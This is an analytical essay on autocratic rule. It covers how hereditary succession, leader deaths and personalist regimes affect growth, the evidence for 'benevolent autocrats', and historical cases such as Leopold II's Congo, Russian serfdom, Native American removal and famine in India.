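At these rates, a country with weak constraints on its leaders would become 46% richer over twenty years under hereditary leaders and 19% richer under others. The gap in annual growth widened to about 1.8 percentage points when Besley and Reynal-Querol compared leaders within the same country and adjusted for the year and earlier income. They found no clear difference between hereditary and other leaders under strong constraints.

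They warn against reading this as cause and effect, and one of their results shows why. When growth over the previous five years was one point higher, the chance that a hereditary regime would end in a given year was 2.6 points lower, compared with an average chance of 4.7%. This fits their theory but, as with long reigns, it could make hereditary rule look better than it is, because dynasties that delivered growth were more likely to survive.

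Their definition also depends on a leader's parents, while Olson's argument depends on the leader's children. A childless king whose father had reigned counts as hereditary, but a general who seized power and is training his son to replace him does not.

The theory itself gives little comfort about an unconstrained ruler. In their model, governing well costs a leader some effort, c, and he values his child's succession at B. If he governs badly, the insiders who choose the next leader will accept his child only if the child is popular, which has a probability π. If he governs well, they accept the child anyway. He therefore governs well if

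(1 − π)B > c

Say B is 10, c is 3 and π is one half. Governing well raises the child's chance of succeeding from 50% to 100%, which is worth 5 to the leader, and he gives up 3 to do it. Suppose instead that nobody can refuse the child. The chance is then 100% whatever the leader does, so governing well can't raise it. He might still want his child to inherit a rich country, as Olson supposed, but he no longer faces pressure from insiders.

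Secure rulers also seem less inclined to limit their own power. Besley, Persson and Reynal-Querol (2016) found that countries were less likely to adopt strong constraints on their leaders when those leaders lasted long enough to die in office.

### A safe heir or no interest in the future

A ruler may stop worrying about succession because his heir is safe, or because he doesn't care what happens after he dies. The two reasons lead to different policies. Suppose a king of 70 expects to live ten more years and could build a dam that costs 100 and brings in 8 a year for forty years. He will collect only 80 himself. If he cares about his heir's income as much as his own, the dam is worth 320 to him and he builds it. If he doesn't care, he leaves it unbuilt, and he would willingly borrow money that falls due after his death.

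Caring about the future can also make a ruler more dangerous. Mao was 72 when he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. He had several motives, and many historians think one was fear that his successors would abandon the revolution, as he believed Khrushchev had done after Stalin. Mao purged Liu Shaoqi during the campaign, which led to perhaps a million or more deaths.

We would learn more from rulers who were old, ill or without heirs. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz come closest to studying such rulers, with data on 181 leaders of autocracies other than monarchies between 1992 and 2019. Repression rose towards the end of long reigns, however the reign ended, and it rose most under rulers who died in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that after decades in power such leaders have few ways to survive other than repression.

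This is weak evidence about indifference to the future. A ruler may repress more because he is old, because he has ruled for a long time or because protests have begun, and these results don't separate the three. Repression may also have kept some of these men in power until they died. The results also don't compare rulers who had heirs with those who had none. Even that comparison could mislead, because a ruler without children may care a great deal about his country or his reputation. Elizabeth I had no child and refused to name an heir for most of her reign, but that doesn't show she was indifferent to what happened to England.

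### If a ruler never needed a successor

A ruler who never aged would need no heir, so he would have no crown prince to fear and there would be no wars of succession. But anyone who wanted the throne would gain nothing by waiting. The 20-year-old son in the earlier example preferred waiting for 30 certain years to a gamble worth 22.5. If his father would never die, the gamble would look much better. Permanent rule therefore removes this cause of violence only if the ruler is also safe from coups.

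Settling the succession might directly save few lives today, because modern autocrats' deaths seldom lead to fighting. Coggins (2015), in *The King is Dead. Long Live the King*, counted 154 leaders who died in office between 1875 and 2004, twelve of them in hereditary systems. None of those twelve deaths led to civil war that year or the next. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a sizeable risk, since even if one such death in ten led to war, there would be a 28% chance of seeing none. But Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* found a similar pattern among all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, with coups in only 6% of the years in which they died. A settled succession might save more lives earlier in the reign, because the ruler would no longer need some purges. The political scientist Myron Rush, in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*,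 thought the expected succession crisis influenced a dictator's rule long before it arrived.

Long-ruling dictators most often leave office by dying. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years and left office after the Cold War, 31% died in office, 24% fell to protests and 10% to coups. Of the personalist rulers aged 65 or over, half died in office. If rulers did not age, other dangers would eventually remove some of them, but that could take a very long time. A ruler who never aged and had a constant 2% chance of losing power each year would have an even chance of lasting 34 years and a 5% chance of lasting 150.

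An autocrat's death in office seldom ends the regime. Good Authority reports that 87% of regimes were still in place a year after the death, and 76% after five years. When leaders left in other ways, only 43% of regimes survived the first year. Among highly personal regimes, 22% collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of institutionalised ones. Most of the regimes that fell gave way to another dictatorship. Some of this stability has little to do with how the ruler left, since insiders who let him stay until he died were probably content with the regime.

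Policy can change even when the regime survives. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tended to ease in the five years after an autocrat left, most of all when he was a personalist who had ruled for twenty years or more. They note that this may be a return to normal after repression rose at the end of his reign. Their figures cover rulers who left office alive as well as those who died in it.

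The Soviet Union changed quickly after Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within a month, his former subordinates announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, and they dropped the case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom the police had accused of murdering Soviet leaders. The amnesty mainly covered people with short sentences, and most political prisoners had to wait. The men who ordered these releases had helped run Stalin's system and had not dared to change it while he was alive.

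China offers a closer comparison, because Deng Xiaoping tried to change policy both before and after Mao's death. In 1975 Deng was running the government day to day and tried to put the economy ahead of political campaigns. Mao removed him in April 1976. Mao died that September, and by the end of 1978 Deng was leading the reforms that let peasants farm for themselves again. Deng would have needed Mao's consent to do this earlier, and Mao had shown that he would not give it.

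Jones and Olken (2004) found that growth improved on average after autocrats died, but successors don't always improve matters. Liptrot (2024) found that the risk of governments seizing property rose during changes of leader only where the departing leader was a personalist. In North Korea, Kim Il-sung groomed his son for years, and the regime did not liberalize after his death in 1994 or after his son's in 2011. An heir whose claim rests on his father's greatness may find it hard to repudiate his father's policies. If so, the settled successions that prevent civil wars may also help keep bad policies in place after the rulers who made them die.

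## Do benevolent autocrats exist, and how widely do outcomes vary?

Deng's reforms are also a standard example of benevolent autocracy, in which a ruler with few constraints uses his freedom to make his country rich. The economist Gary Becker argued in 2010 that visionary leaders can accomplish more under autocracy because they need not heed legislatures, courts or the media. William Easterly, a development economist at New York University, quotes and disputes this argument in *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011). He accepts that most very fast growth has happened under autocrats, but he doubts that they deserve the credit.

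### The usual examples

Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) reports that income per person grew by an average of 6.3% a year under him, enough to multiply it by six in thirty years. He had a strong party around him, held regular elections that opponents had little chance of winning, and needed foreign companies that could easily have gone elsewhere. In 1963 his government, together with Britain and Malaya, detained more than a hundred left-wing politicians and trade unionists without trial. Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition member of parliament, was later detained without trial for 23 years.

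Park Chung Hee took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961, and income per person grew by 6.4% a year until his intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979. He relied on American troops and aid, and he held a presidential election in 1963 under American pressure. After winning a fairly close election in 1971, he imposed a constitution that ended direct presidential elections. His agents kidnapped the losing candidate, Kim Dae-jung, from a Tokyo hotel in 1973. In 1975 the state hanged eight men within a day of their final appeal, and a court acquitted them in 2007.

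Deng never had Mao's personal power and had to bargain with other party elders, some of whom wanted much slower market reform. In June 1989 he sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and the soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Paul Kagame has dominated Rwanda since 1994 and has relied heavily on foreign aid. Several of his critics have gone to prison or died violently abroad, including a former intelligence chief who was strangled in a Johannesburg hotel around New Year 2014. Rwanda's government denied responsibility.

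So these men were benevolent at most towards people who didn't oppose them. They also depended on parties, colleagues, investors or foreign governments that could have punished them for bad policy, so their records are weak evidence of how a ruler who depends on nobody would behave.

### Most miracles are autocratic, but most autocracies are not miracles

Easterly's main reply is that people often confuse the share of growth miracles that happen under autocrats with the share of autocrats who produce miracles. In this invented example, there are 100 autocracies and 50 democracies.

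| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth miracles | 9 | 1 |
| Ordinary growth | 76 | 49 |
| Growth disasters | 15 | 0 |

Only 9% of the autocracies had a miracle and 15% had a disaster, so a country that chose autocracy in the hope of a miracle would be more likely to get a disaster. Someone who studies only miracles will miss this and conclude that autocracy works, because nine of the ten miracles are autocratic.

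Outcomes under real autocrats follow the same general pattern, though not these numbers. In an essay for Prospect, Easterly writes that the list of autocratic disasters is as long as the list of autocratic miracles, and he names Mugabe's Zimbabwe and the Kims' North Korea among the disasters. NYU DRI's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* contrasts Lee with Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who crowned himself emperor of the Central African Republic.

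To show that good autocrats exist, we need evidence that the rulers caused the growth. Some autocrats will preside over booms by luck, just as some people who toss a coin ten times will get eight heads. The argument that Lee was a good autocrat, Bokassa was a bad one, and we should want more rulers like Lee is therefore circular if the only evidence that a ruler was good is that his economy grew.

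### What happens to growth when a leader dies

The best evidence of that kind comes from leaders who died in office. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) takes an approach similar to Kokkonen and Sundell's work on monarchs. It examines 57 leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, so slow growth was unlikely to have caused the change of leader. It compares average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

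Growth would change somewhat between two such periods even if leaders didn't matter. The question is whether it changed more than usual. If σ is the normal year-to-year variation in growth, T is the number of years in each period, and θ is the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, then the variance of the change around a death, divided by its normal variance, is

J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

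A J of 1 would mean that leaders made no difference. Jones and Olken found a J of 1.31. With T at 5 and σ at 6 percentage points, this gives a θ of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. The calculation assumes that successive leaders are unrelated in quality. If they tend to be alike, the true effect is larger. Jones and Olken also ran the test on dates five or six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual.

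The effect came from autocrats, for whom a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found a particularly strong effect where there were no political parties and none where parties existed. The effect was also much stronger where there was no legislature. European monarchs' ability likewise mattered mainly when parliaments were weak.

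In some countries, growth rose sharply after an autocrat died. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao, from the start of the data until his death, and 5.9% afterwards. Samora Machel of Mozambique nationalised all private land and fought a guerrilla war, and growth averaged −7.7% a year during his eleven years in power. After he died, his successor moved towards free markets and peace, and growth averaged 2.4%.

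But growth was almost as likely to fall after a leader's death as to rise. Annual growth rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 after democratic leaders died, a difference that could be due to chance. The results show that autocrats differ in their effect on growth, but not whether that effect is good or bad on average. A leader's time in office also didn't predict whether growth rose or fell, which supports neither the view that autocrats improve with experience nor Acton's view that power makes them worse.

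World income per person has grown by about 2% a year. An autocrat one standard deviation better than average would raise that to about 4%, which is very good but well short of Lee's or Park's record. If leader quality follows a bell curve, about one ruler in forty could add 4 percentage points by himself. Easterly agrees that Jones and Olken's work is the most rigorous support for benevolent autocrats, but thinks the effect they find is too small and too temporary to explain the famous growth miracles.

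### How much credit a ruler deserves

It is easier to show that leaders matter in general than to show that Lee mattered. Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth using a method first developed to measure how much teachers add to their pupils' test scores. They take average growth under a leader and subtract growth in the rest of the region in the same years, since a commodity boom may lift every country nearby. They then adjust for growth under the country's other leaders, because a country may grow quickly whoever runs it.

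What remains still contains a lot of luck, so they shrink it towards zero. Leaving out the adjustment for lasting differences between countries, the fraction of the remaining growth that a leader gets credit for is

ψ = s² / (s² + v²/T)

where s is how much leaders really differ, v is how much growth varies from year to year for other reasons, and T is the leader's time in office. In countries that were not established democracies, s was 1.35 percentage points and v was about 5. A leader with five years in office therefore gets credit for 27% of his apparent success, and one with thirty years gets 69%. Short reigns tell us very little, since a few good harvests could account for most of the record.

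Singapore's growth under Lee was 6.3%, of which about 3 points remain after comparison with the region and with Singapore's other leaders. Shrinking that estimate reduces it to 2.1 points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 3.5. Lee therefore probably made Singapore grow faster, but two-thirds of the growth under him would be credited to other things. Park's contribution was 1.8 points and was also statistically distinguishable from zero. Deng's was not, because China's growth has been very erratic and was high under most of its other leaders too. Kagame is not in the ranking because he was still in office when the data ended in 2014. Easterly had earlier warned that Rwanda's growth under Kagame coincided with good years for most developing countries.

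The method may understate Deng's contribution. His reforms probably helped his successors too, and their fast growth then lowers the estimate of his own effect. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their method would give too little credit to a leader who permanently changed a country. In other ways the method favors rulers, because it credits them with their finance ministers' achievements. It attributes Brazil's boom under Emílio Médici to him, although many people credit his minister Delfim Netto.

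Of the 646 leaders who served at least three years and had complete growth records, 602 made contributions to growth indistinguishable from zero. The table divides them using Easterly and Pennings's counts, and the group totals are approximate.

| | Established democracies | All other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | About 174 | About 472 |
| Clearly good for growth | 11 (6%) | 15 (3%) |
| Clearly bad for growth | 5 (3%) | 13 (3%) |

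Leaders of established democracies were, if anything, more likely to stand out as good, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were better leaders. Growth is steadier in democracies, so a given effect is easier to see, and four of the eleven governed Japan during its recovery and boom after the Second World War. The category of other countries also includes many elected leaders. Seretse Khama, the highest-ranked leader of all, won multiparty elections in Botswana, so he is a poor example of the benefits of autocracy.

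Easterly and Pennings also ran simulations in which they knew each leader's true effect on growth. When they judged leaders by average growth alone, the typical error was 3.2 percentage points. When they assumed that every leader had the same effect, it was only 1.5, and their own method reduced it slightly further, to 1.3. On this evidence, crediting an autocrat with the growth that occurred under him is less accurate than assuming he had the same effect as any other leader.

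### Why autocracies vary so much

Growth varies far more under autocracy than under democracy. Easterly used data for 1960 to 2008 to separate differences in long-run growth between countries from swings in growth within each country.

| Standard deviation of growth, in percentage points | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries' long-run averages | 1.75 | 0.76 |
| From year to year within a country | 5.4 | 2.6 |

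Both figures are at least twice as large for autocracies. But more than 90% of the variance in autocracies comes from swings within countries, mostly while the same ruler is in power. In one data set on leaders, average growth rates differed between autocrats by 3.3 points. When Easterly simulated random growth with no leader effects, the averages still differed by 2.9 points, because an average over a few years of erratic growth is misleading. Removing the part due to chance leaves a real spread of about 1.5 points, close to the estimates above. That figure is uncertain, because the gap between the real and simulated results was larger in another data set.

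The wide spread in growth rates is therefore weak evidence that autocrats differ enormously in quality. Easterly's results better fit another explanation, that democracies cope better with shocks such as a fall in commodity prices. Open political and economic competition may help people adjust, whereas in an autocracy a shock can break up the ruling coalition and make the damage worse. But autocracies are more often poor, at war and dependent on exporting a few commodities. When Easterly took such differences into account, autocracy no longer reliably predicted volatile growth.

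Easterly and Pennings estimate that the real standard deviation of leader quality is 1.35 percentage points of annual growth in countries that aren't established democracies and 1.04 in those that are, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups may differ more in how long leaders stay in office. Suppose two similar countries would otherwise grow at 2% a year, but one gets a ruler one standard deviation above average and the other gets one equally far below. After twenty years under those autocrats, the first country would be about 70% richer than the second. After five years under democratic leaders, it would be about 11% richer.

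### The personalist penalty

Easterly and Pennings group most autocracies together, whereas Blattman and colleagues separate personalist dictatorships from institutionalised ones. As mentioned earlier, average growth was 1.37% a year in personalist autocracies, 2.31% in institutionalised ones and 2.4% in democracies. At these rates, an institutionalised autocracy would be about 59% richer after fifty years than a personalist one that started equally rich.

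Raw averages can mislead, because personalist rulers may come to power in countries that would have grown slowly anyway. Blattman and colleagues therefore follow the same countries over time. In their model, income per person (in logarithms) in country c and year t is

y(c,t) = αA(c,t) + πP(c,t) + past income + country effect + year effect + error

A is 1 for any autocracy and 0 for a democracy, and P is 1 only for a personalist autocracy. So α measures the difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and π is the extra effect of personalist rule. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect removes shocks that hit every country, such as a world recession. The model includes income in the previous four years because regimes often change during an economic slump. Without it, a recession that helped a dictator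 take power might be counted as an effect of his rule.

The results depend heavily on how Blattman and colleagues measure personalist rule. The table gives their estimates of π, expressed as the percentage change in income in the first year after a country moves from institutionalised to personalist autocracy.

| Measure of personalist rule | First-year effect on income | Distinguishable from chance? |
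|---|---|---|
| Offices held by the ruler and freedom from army and party | −1.0% | Yes |
| Branches of government that can veto policy | −0.9% | Yes |
| Geddes and colleagues' classification of whole regimes | −0.6% | No |
| Geddes and colleagues' personalism index | +0.1% | No |
| Polity's rating of executive constraints | +0.1% | No |
| Rating of legal limits on the executive | +0.2% | No |

If the penalty is real, it accumulates over time, because each year's income depends partly on the previous year's. Income in institutionalised autocracies did not differ significantly from income in democracies on any of the six measures. Where autocracies as a whole did worse than democracies, the personalist ones accounted for the difference.

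The six measures disagree partly because they often classify the same ruler differently. The personalism index puts more weight on control over the security forces, which may matter less to a factory owner than whether anyone can veto a decree. The measures also cover different countries. Polity and the two measures by Geddes and colleagues leave out very small countries and have gaps for some large ones. When Blattman and colleagues restrict other data sets to the same countries, even the general disadvantage of autocracies shrinks. The choice of income data matters too, and with other versions the penalty under the measure that classifies whole regimes is larger and usually significant. The Becker Friedman Institute, in its summary of the paper, stresses that whether a penalty appears depends on the measure.

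Two clear results out of six would be unlikely if personalist rule made no difference, but the personalism index alone shows no penalty. Something the model doesn't capture, such as a conflict, may also happen when a ruler concentrates power. I think a penalty is more likely than not, but its size is unknown.

The possible causes also vary with the measure. On the first measure in the table, private investment was lower under personalist rule, but public investment was not. Productivity was about 1.3% lower in the first year than in institutionalised autocracies, and riots were about nine percentage points more likely in a given year, against an average of 25%. On the veto measure, which also showed the worse schooling and child mortality, personalist governments collected less tax and had weaker administrations, and civil war was more likely.

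Official growth figures may hide some of the damage. The economist Luis Martínez compared them with satellite records of countries' lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by roughly a third. If that applied to the average institutionalised autocracy, its true growth would be about 1.7% instead of 2.31%, clearly below the democratic average. This is only a rough illustration, because Martínez studied a shorter and later period. Blattman and colleagues used his approach to check whether misreporting could explain the gap between the two kinds of autocracy, and found no consistent evidence that it does. Misreporting seems to be a bigger problem for their claim that institutionalised autocracies do as well as democracies.

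### Health, freedom and giving up power

A ruler can be good for growth and bad in other ways, or the reverse. Under Mao, growth was poor and tens of millions of people starved, but life expectancy in China rose from somewhere in the forties around 1950 to over sixty by the time he died, as the state spread vaccination, basic medicine and schooling. In Rwanda, deaths before the age of five fell from about 180 per 1,000 children in 2000 to about 40 two decades later. This looks like a real achievement by Kagame's government, which also jails its critics. The government can't take credit for all of the improvement, though, because child deaths fell in most poor countries over the same period and Rwanda was recovering from a genocide.

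Average differences in health between regimes seem small in the short run. A move from democracy to personalist rule raised child mortality by about 0.2% in the first year, on Blattman and colleagues' first measure. That change would be too small to notice in any one country, though it could become important over decades.

The famous benevolent autocrats do worst on freedom. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes Singapore as partly free and China and Rwanda as not free. South Korea and Taiwan became free only after their autocrats or the autocrats' successors gave way. Autocracies rate poorly partly by definition, since a country where people can vote out the ruler is not an autocracy. Even so, growth figures leave out most of what an autocrat's opponents lose, such as the 23 years Chia Thye Poh spent in detention in Singapore.

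A better sign of benevolence might be giving up power that a ruler could have kept. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan pressed his country to adopt elections, although many of his subjects didn't want them, and abdicated in 2006. Julius Nyerere stepped down as president of Tanzania in 1985. Juan Carlos of Spain inherited most of Francisco Franco's powers in 1975 and by 1978 had accepted a constitution that left him almost none. However, strikes and a growing opposition would have made it hard to rule as Franco had.

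These rulers were sometimes harsh. In the early 1990s, Bhutan's government drove out around 100,000 people of Nepali descent, perhaps a sixth of the population, under the same king who later gave his people the vote. A ruler can sincerely want to share power with the people he regards as his own and still treat others terribly. Nyerere's government moved millions of peasants into planned villages in the 1970s, often by force.

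A ruler who gives up the top office may also keep more power than it appears. Lee stepped down as prime minister in 1990 but stayed in the cabinet until 2011, when his son had been prime minister for seven years. Deng gave up his last party post in 1989 but still revived his economic reforms in 1992 by touring southern China.

Nobody seems to have counted voluntary exits well, but they are probably rare among long-serving rulers. Of the autocrats who ruled for at least twenty years and whose rule ended after the Cold War, 65% died in office or fell to protests or coups, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. The other 35% include rulers who lost elections or wars as well as those who chose to leave.

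### When a country gets only one draw

A wide spread between good and bad rulers does less harm if a country changes rulers often. Suppose that growth would be 2% a year under an average ruler, and that the standard deviation between rulers is 1.35 percentage points, which is Easterly and Pennings's estimate for countries that aren't established democracies. One country has a single ruler for fifty years. Another has ten unrelated rulers for five years each, so good and bad ones partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of its average growth falls to 0.43 points (1.35 divided by the square root of 10). The table shows how many times richer each country would be after fifty years.

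| | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler for fifty years | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 5.2 times |
| Ten rulers for five years each | 2.2 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |

Someone who cared only about average income might prefer the single ruler. The midpoint between 1.4 and 5.2 is 3.3, higher than the midpoint of about 2.7 for the country with ten rulers, because growth compounds. But an extra dollar is usually worth more to people who have little. The calculation also leaves out harms that later growth can't reverse, such as killings by a bad ruler.

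It also assumes that good and bad rulers last equally long. Suppose half of all rulers are good and half are bad. If a country can remove the bad ones after five years but keeps the good ones for fifteen, it will spend three-quarters of its time under good rulers. If the good ones retire after ten years and the bad ones stay for thirty, it will spend three-quarters of its time under bad rulers. Relying on rulers to leave voluntarily risks the second outcome, because the ones who agree to go are probably not the ones people most need to remove.

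A good autocrat's achievements may also be fragile. *Institutions as Insurance* examines 59 deaths of leaders in office. Later, 6.7% of successors lost power by irregular means in countries with well-established rules of succession, compared with 44.8% in countries without them. The sample is small, and countries with established rules are probably more stable in other ways. The paper also found that autocracies with strong and weak institutions grew at almost the same rate, about 3.7% a year, so fast growth doesn't help predict what will happen once the ruler is gone. It estimates a roughly 40% chance that Kagame's successor will lose power irregularly.

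Replacing rulers can do harm, as coups and wars of succession show, and a country with an excellent ruler would lose something by changing him. But people can't easily identify an excellent ruler in advance, and even after he has governed for decades, the country's economic growth usually can't show whether he is one. A mistaken choice might mean a few bad years if people can replace the ruler, but otherwise they have to live with it for as long as he stays in power.

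## How have rulers treated people they did not need?

People who can't remove a bad ruler may still have some influence over him, because he needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. But some rulers have needed very little from particular groups. A ruler may want a group's labour but not need its consent. He may want its land and see the people living there as an obstacle. Or he may live off oil revenue and neither need nor fear most of his subjects. People who disagree about how an AI-empowered ruler would behave draw opposite conclusions from some of the same cases.

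### One king, two countries

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than eighty times the size of Belgium, which he never visited. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats the two reigns as a natural experiment. Because the same man ruled both countries in the same years, neither the selection of ruthless people for power nor the gradual effect of power on character can explain why he treated the two countries so differently.

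In Belgium, Leopold had more power than most constitutional monarchs and twice got rid of cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he still had to work with parliament. Bueno de Mesquita credits him with promoting large public works and labour reforms, including an 1889 law that barred children under twelve from employment and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is that Leopold needed a large winning coalition in Belgium and a tiny one in the Congo.

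The Belgian coalition was large only by the standards of the time. When the reign began, about 137,000 of nearly six million people could vote, a little over 2%. Most of the workers who gained from the reforms of the 1880s had no vote, but they could stop the mines and factories. In 1886 strikes and riots spread through the industrial towns, and labour laws followed. The workers' ability to strike and riot may therefore have mattered as much as the size of the electorate. Ministers and legislators also deserve much of the credit that Bueno de Mesquita gives the king.

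Leopold answered to nobody who lived in the Congo. In 1891 and 1892 he declared the land and everything that grew wild on it to be state property, and he gave companies the right to collect rubber over huge areas. Lowes and Montero describe in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* how two of these companies, Abir and Anversoise, worked. Each man had to deliver about four kilos of dried rubber every two weeks, which took around ten of the fourteen days in one area. If he fell short, armed sentries might whip him, hold his family hostage or kill him. They also imprisoned village chiefs, 44 of them around a single post in July 1902.

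Leopold could not do this alone, so he needed ways to make other people willing to enforce the system. The companies recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo, who had fewer ties to the villagers, and rewarded European agents for delivering more rubber. Soldiers had to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it. Some cut hands off living people to make up the number. One soldier told a Danish missionary that his superiors killed soldiers who failed to bring in rubber.

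The timing suggests that greed mattered as well as the lack of constraint. The Congolese had as little say in 1886 as in 1896, but the worst violence came after the invention of the pneumatic tyre made rubber valuable. The state's income from its lands rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901. Before the boom, the Congo had brought Leopold close to bankruptcy. He demanded revenue and left the methods largely to officials and companies, whose distance from Brussels gave them considerable freedom.

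Racism is another possible explanation for the contrast with Belgium. To test it, Bueno de Mesquita looks at Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was African and also relied on a small coalition. He stole enormous sums while his subjects stayed poor, and torture was more common under him than in most of Africa. So a ruler can plunder the Congo without being racist. But the comparison doesn't rule out that racism influenced Leopold or his agents, who might have hesitated to take hostages from Belgian villages.

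### How many people died in the Congo

Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed for Leopold's profit. Lowes and Montero use the same figure for deaths between 1880 and 1920, a period that begins before Leopold's state existed and ends twelve years after he gave it up.

Nobody counted the Congo's population in 1885, so every estimate of how far it fell starts with a guess. If about 10 million people lived there in the early 1920s, the population had fallen by 10 million from a starting figure of 20 million, or by 1.2 million from a starting figure of 11.2 million. Modern estimates of the decline span this range. They include births that never took place as well as deaths.

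Disease directly killed more people than soldiers did. Sleeping sickness alone may have killed half a million in 1901. But forced labour kept people from their fields, and hungry people fleeing through the forest were more likely to fall ill and infect others. Leopold's rule clearly contributed to a vast number of deaths, but the figure of ten million is too uncertain for ranking him against other rulers.

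The damage also lasted. Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside the former borders of the two rubber concessions with people just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the areas on either side were probably similar beforehand. The concessions lasted only 14 years, but more than a century later the people inside had less education, less wealth and worse health. Village chiefs there were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. The areas outside the concessions also belonged to Leopold, so these differences don't capture all the harm he did.

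### Russian serfs

In the 1850s, private landlords in Russia owned about 23 million serfs. A landlord could flog his serfs, sell them, or send them to the army or Siberia, and after 1767 the law forbade them to petition the ruler against him. The historian Steven Hoch studied the records of Petrovskoe, a large estate in Tambov province. He found that its serfs ate fairly well by the standards of European peasants, but that over two years in the 1820s the bailiff had most of the working men flogged.

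Like Olson's stationary bandits, landlords had more reason than rubber agents to keep their workers alive. In a hypothetical example, a man produces 10 a year for thirty years if he has time to grow his own food, or 25 a year for two years if his master works him to death. An agent who will go home after two years gets more by working him to death (50 rather than 20), but a landlord who will keep the estate for thirty years gets more by leaving him time to grow food (300 rather than 50).

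A landlord's need for labour protects a particular serf only if serfs are hard to replace. If the landlord could replace each dead man at no cost, he would get 750 over thirty years by working men to death.

Some landlords were sadists. Darya Saltykova, a noblewoman with an estate near Moscow, tortured serfs for years while officials ignored their complaints. A petition finally reached Catherine the Great, and in 1768 a court found Saltykova guilty of killing 38 people. Such cases seem to have been rare, though serfs had so few ways to complain that we would not expect to hear of most of them.

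Greed was a more common motive. A Russian law of 1803 let landlords free serfs together with land, but fewer than 2% of serfs gained their freedom this way over the next half century. Most landlords weren't willing to give up much income for people who had no hold over them. This is weaker evidence of what they would have done if freeing their serfs had cost them nothing.

Serfdom also hurt production. The economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition all improved after the tsar abolished serfdom in 1861. One likely reason is that a serf who produced more could expect his landlord to demand more the next year. Russia as a whole would have gained from freeing the serfs earlier, but the landlords had no assurance of sharing in the gain.

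### People in the way

The United States mainly wanted land from Native Americans. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives, and over the next decade the government drove about 80,000 people west of the Mississippi. The Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and prosperous farms. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws did not apply in their territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. A common estimate is that about 4,000 of the 16,000 Cherokee the government removed died as a result.

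The government that did this was constrained by voters, who could remove it, and many of them wanted the land. The Cherokee could not vote, so they were in more danger because the government answered to settlers. Gold drew settlers to California from 1848. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that soldiers, state militias and vigilantes killed about 9,500 to 16,000 Native people there from 1846 to 1873. Disease and hunger killed many more.

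People who could fight sometimes won better terms. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue that American settlers and the government tended to buy Native American land when taking it by force would have been expensive. As a larger standing army made force cheaper, war replaced negotiation. The Lakota, for example, pushed the army out of several forts and in 1868 obtained a treaty that guaranteed them the Black Hills. After prospectors found gold there, Congress voted in 1876 to stop the Lakota's food rations unless they gave up the hills. The Lakota needed the rations because hunters had by then destroyed most of the buffalo.

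This case complicates the idea that rulers are cruel mainly out of fear. Armed resistance provoked massacres, but Native Americans also lost most of what they had left because they could no longer resist. A ruler with enough land and no settlers to please would lack the motive for this dispossession, though he might still have plans that required other people to move.

### Famine in India

The British government in India needed Indian taxes and soldiers, but it lost very little when any particular villager died. Some people argue that famines in India stopped once Indians governed themselves. The last great famine under British rule, in Bengal in 1943, killed perhaps three million people, and independent India has had nothing comparable.

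Famines are usually easy to prevent if a government acts early by giving the poorest people wages or food. The economist Amartya Sen argues that elected leaders who face a free press will do this because voters would punish them for a famine. He points out that no functioning democracy has ever had a major famine. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found support for part of this argument in data on Indian states from 1958 to 1992. When harvests fell, governments increased food distribution and relief more in states where newspapers had more readers.

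But most of the decline in famine came before independence. After the famine of 1899–1900, India had no disaster on the same scale until 1943. By then the government had written rules for famine relief, and railways could carry grain to districts where crops had failed. Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that poor rains caused far fewer deaths once a district had a railway. The war made 1943 exceptional, because Japan's occupation of Burma cut off rice imports and the British government was reluctant to spare ships to bring grain from elsewhere.

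Sen's critics have also found counterexamples. Olivier Rubin, a political scientist, cites famines under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Some demographers think tens of thousands of people died in the Indian state of Maharashtra during the drought of the early 1970s. Sen could reply that these governments were not fully functioning democracies or that the disasters were small, but excluding every apparent exception would make his claim less informative. Sen and Jean Drèze also stress that Indian democracy has done much less about ordinary malnutrition, which seldom makes headlines, than about famine.

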